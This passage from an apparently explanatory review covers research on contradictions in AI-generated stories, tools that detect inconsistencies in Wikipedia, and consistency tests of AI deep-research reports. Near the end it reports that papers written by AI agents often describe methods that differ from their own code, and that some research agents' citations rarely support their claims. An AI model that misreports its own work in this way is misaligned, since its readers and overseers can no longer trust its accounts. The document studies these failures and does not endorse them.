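density = errors / (words / 10,000).

They calculate it for each story and then average over stories. These are some of the results, for models from 2025 or before:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
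| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o averaged the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. GPT-5's average of 0.09 errors means that the checker found none in at least 91% of its stories. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure is at least 63%.

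Stories written from a minimal plot had the highest error density for most models, and errors in details, time and plot were the most common. The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so length is a much weaker predictor of Claude's errors.

Passages that contradict each other about time or place are often far apart. The average gap was 31.0% of the story's length for geography and 29.7% for dates, or about 2,800 and 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. For shifts in perspective, the average gap was only 4.7%. A checker that reads one chapter at a time could therefore find most shifts in perspective but would miss many contradictory dates.

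Short tests can also end before some contradictions appear. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), AI agents developed stories in simulated worlds over 20 steps. Stopping after ten steps would have missed 36.9% of the contradictions in one group of models and 56.1% in a group of leading models. Stopping halfway would miss 50% if contradictions appeared at a steady rate, so these figures don't show that contradictions generally become more frequent as a story goes on. Conflicts about identity and relationships tended to come early, while conflicts about characters' condition and facts about the world came later.

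Li and colleagues found that in two open Qwen models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher average entropy than the text as a whole, so the models were less certain which word to write next in those passages. A checker with access to the models' word probabilities could examine the uncertain passages first. But a model can also contradict itself where its entropy is low, and the averages can't be used to estimate how many errors this method would miss.

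### Testing the checker

To test their checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, with 200 errors from each of the five groups. The checker found 550 (55%). It did best on errors in details (62.5%) and worst on errors of style (35%). Two professional web novelists who also read the stories found 17.1% of the errors according to the paper's text, but an average of 13.9% according to its table.

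The novelists' result is weak evidence of how well people can find errors in stories. Each novelist finished all 200 stories within two days, for $1 per story. Assuming eight-hour days, they had less than five minutes on average to read each story, find and classify its errors, and copy out the quotations. The checker did better than these hurried readers, but more careful readers might improve on their result.

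A checker that finds 55% of planted errors probably undercounts natural ones too. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) identifies another cause of undercounting. The benchmark's released code counts how many of the 19 error types occur at least once, so four conflicting dates in one story count as one error.

For the best models, though, false alarms could matter more than misses. In the planted-error test, the checker raised 72 alarms that matched no planted error, an average of 0.36 per story. Some of these may have been real errors that nobody planted. They made up only 12% of its alarms because each story had five planted errors. GPT-5's stories averaged 0.09 alarms each, so even a false-alarm rate much lower than 0.36 per story could account for most of them. Checking GPT-5's alarms by hand would show how many are real.

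The checker compares passages in pairs, so it can also miss conflicts among three or more claims. It sometimes catches them anyway, because the model that compares two passages has read the rest of the story. In one story, a box of books is labeled "Donations - 1983", and a character says that her grandmother donated them when she was in middle school. These conflict only because the character was in middle school in the late 1970s, and the checker used that third fact. The planted-error test results don't include a separate success rate for conflicts among three or more claims.

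Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checker does not recognise when a writer intended a contradiction, such as one that sets up a surprise ending. Its instructions give the example of a character who says "I've never seen this woman" although an earlier passage shows the two together. They classify this as a faulty memory, but in a crime story it may be a lie. Keeping a separate set of claims for each speaker would avoid this false alarm, but it wouldn't work for an unreliable narrator, whose false claims look like facts about the story's world until the ending.

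### Keeping track of the story

One way to prevent contradictions is for the model to keep a record of what has happened. Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, writes a story one chapter at a time and records each character's current condition, important past events, and unresolved plot threads, such as an unanswered question. Before each chapter, the model receives this record and an outline instead of the earlier chapters, though it can search or reread them. After writing the chapter, it updates the record.

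For stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, Wan and Chen compared this with a rolling summary that the model rewrites after every chapter. They first had to change how they counted errors. When a judge model read whole stories by an earlier version of the system, it reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and only 9.3 at 100,000. That is half as many per word, probably because the judge could not list every contradiction in such a long text.

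Their solution was to mark roughly the last 10,000 words and ask the judge to report only contradictions that surface there, using everything before as evidence. One type, abandoned plot elements, still covers the whole story. They also count every reported contradiction instead of every type. These are the contradictions per 10,000 words:

| Writing model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
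|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

NSTAgent produced fewer contradictions in every comparison except GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words, where the difference was not statistically significant. At 100,000 words, it reduced the density of contradictions by 39% for DeepSeek and 23% for Luna. Removing either part of the system raised the density in DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories, from 8.4 to 9.4 without the record and to 9.8 without the ability to reread and correct earlier chapters.

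To test whether the judge missed more contradictions when the relevant facts were far apart, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of openly contradictory statements, up to 101,000 words apart. The judge found all of them, although it put one in the wrong group. An earlier, weaker judge had found only 53% in the longest stories. Because the planted contradictions were conspicuous, this result is little evidence of how well the judge finds subtle errors. The judge also reported a contradiction of the relevant type for six of 24 pairs of compatible statements, and it often reported a single planted contradiction under several types. The densities in the table are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how many errors a novel contains.

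Error densities from different studies aren't comparable. Li and colleagues report 0.54 errors per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, while Wan and Chen report an average of 6.2 types of error when a newer DeepSeek model writes a 10,000-word story in one go. The newer model isn't necessarily eleven times worse, because the two studies used different judges, instructions and prompts.

The stories show how a summary loses facts. In one story, Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. The rolling summary later gives the year as "approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 her date of birth is 6 February 1963. In NSTAgent's version of the same plot, her birth year is 1969, and its record repeats that year to the end.

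But a record can also preserve a mistake. In another story, NSTAgent introduced a Bishop Armitage but called him Bishop Haldane from chapter 4 on. It copied the new name into its record, and the later chapters repeated it. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and six in the version with a rolling summary. The system doesn't automatically compare new entries with the earlier text. The model can search that text, but GPT-5.6 Luna rarely did. The record is already a list of claims, so a program could check each new name, date or place against it before the model writes the next chapter.

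*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) introduces NarraWorld, a memory that also separates facts about the world from what each character believes. Suppose Leo puts a key in a drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. If the memory stores only the key's latest location, the story may have Leo go straight to the book, although he can't know the key is there. NarraWorld records both the key's location and Leo's belief that it is still in the drawer, so he looks there first.

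On 200 ConStory-Bench prompts, the judge model found 0.185 errors per 10,000 words in stories GPT-5 wrote with this memory, 0.200 when GPT-5 saw the complete story so far, and 0.385 with Graphiti, a more general memory system. Human readers found 0.095, 0.096 and 0.289, respectively. The memory therefore seems about as good as rereading everything, which would matter most when a story is too long to reread at every step. The judge model and the readers agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across the paper's human evaluations.

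### Conflicting claims in Wikipedia

Encyclopedia articles can also contradict each other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system that takes one claim from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it.

CLAIRE has to keep looking for contradictions after it finds support for a claim, whereas ordinary fact-checking can stop there. For example, a fact-checker that read only one Wikipedia table would wrongly confirm its claim that the French title Duke of Châtellerault dates from 1492. Another passage says that the first duke received the title in 1515, and 1492 is the year he was born.

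CLAIRE searches, reads what it finds, and uses it to choose the next search, for up to ten steps. It can also get help telling apart people or things with the same name, and get explanations of technical terms. It then scores the claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent and shows the evidence to a person, who decides whether it is.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven said it made them more confident. The study was small, and Semnani and colleagues chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. On a typical article, an editor would spend more of the time on false alarms.

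To estimate how common inconsistencies are, Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as inconsistent, which is 3.3% of the sample. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, or 37.6 million to 121.9 million inconsistent facts across the English Wikipedia. The true rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE misses some inconsistencies.

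This figure counts both facts in a contradiction as inconsistent, although one of them may be right, so it is not the share of facts that are false. The paper also gives rates for five subjects, from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. All five are above the overall 3.3%, so either other subjects have much lower rates or the subject rates were calculated differently.

Inconsistencies in Wikipedia also affect tests that use it as an answer key. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking benchmark, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with other evidence in Wikipedia. A model that finds the conflicting evidence and rejects the claim is marked wrong, although its answer is reasonable.

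Semnani and colleagues also built WikiCollide, a benchmark of 955 facts, 331 of them inconsistent. More than half of the inconsistencies involve numbers, and 23% involve numbers, often years, that differ by one. These contradictions are accidental, so they may be a better guide to ordinary errors than planted ones. But people found them with CLAIRE's help, so the benchmark may contain too few of the kinds that CLAIRE tends to miss.

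With GPT-4o, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 75.1% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. A simpler method that retrieved passages once and judged them together reached 73.0%. False alarms often came from different people with the same name, rounded numbers, translated titles, facts about different periods, and statements of what someone believed. Extracting the claims carefully would prevent several of these.

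### Research reports written by AI agents

Deep research systems are AI agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. Most tests of these reports check their accuracy and citations, but a few also check whether a report contradicts itself.

In *TVIR*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on 100 research tasks that called for both text and pictures. A judge model, GPT-5.2, looked for factual and logical contradictions within each report and converted the number it found into a score out of 100. The systems' average scores ranged from 76.2 to 92.4, so the judge reported at least some contradictions for every system.

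The lowest score came from the paper's own system, TVIR-Agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model with an ordinary search tool scored 84.0. One possible cause is that TVIR-Agent writes each section with access to only the titles, summaries and subheadings of the earlier ones, so a figure it gave earlier may be missing from its input. Differences in length could also matter, because the score depends on the number of contradictions and a longer report has room for more.

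Reports can be consistent even when their citations don't support their claims. Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research scored 88.5 for consistency but 15.0 for citation support, and Grok 4.1 scored 89.2 and 17.7. Ma and colleagues did not test the judge on planted contradictions, so it may have missed many contradictions.

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) used human judgments instead. Three trained annotators compared pairs of reports on eight qualities, including whether definitions, premises and numbers stayed compatible throughout. These comparisons show which report is better but not how many contradictions either contains. Zhao and colleagues also found that superficial features such as wordiness often swayed judge models, which is a reason to require two quotations for every contradiction a judge reports.

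Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, use "self-consistency" to mean the overlap between reports that answer the same question. They gave one commercial system a cybersecurity question ten times and compared the reports. In the median pair, only 12% of the people, organisations and other named things in either report appeared in both, and less than 2% of the citations did. Two reports can mention different things without contradicting each other, so this measures how much the system's coverage varies rather than whether its claims conflict.

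A report can also be internally consistent but conflict with the work it describes. *Beyond the Text* (2026) compared research papers written by AI agents with the accompanying code and data. Of 96 projects, 28 had at least one problem, most often a method in the code that differed substantially from the one in the paper. The reported results were reproducible for 33 projects, and only 25 passed both checks.
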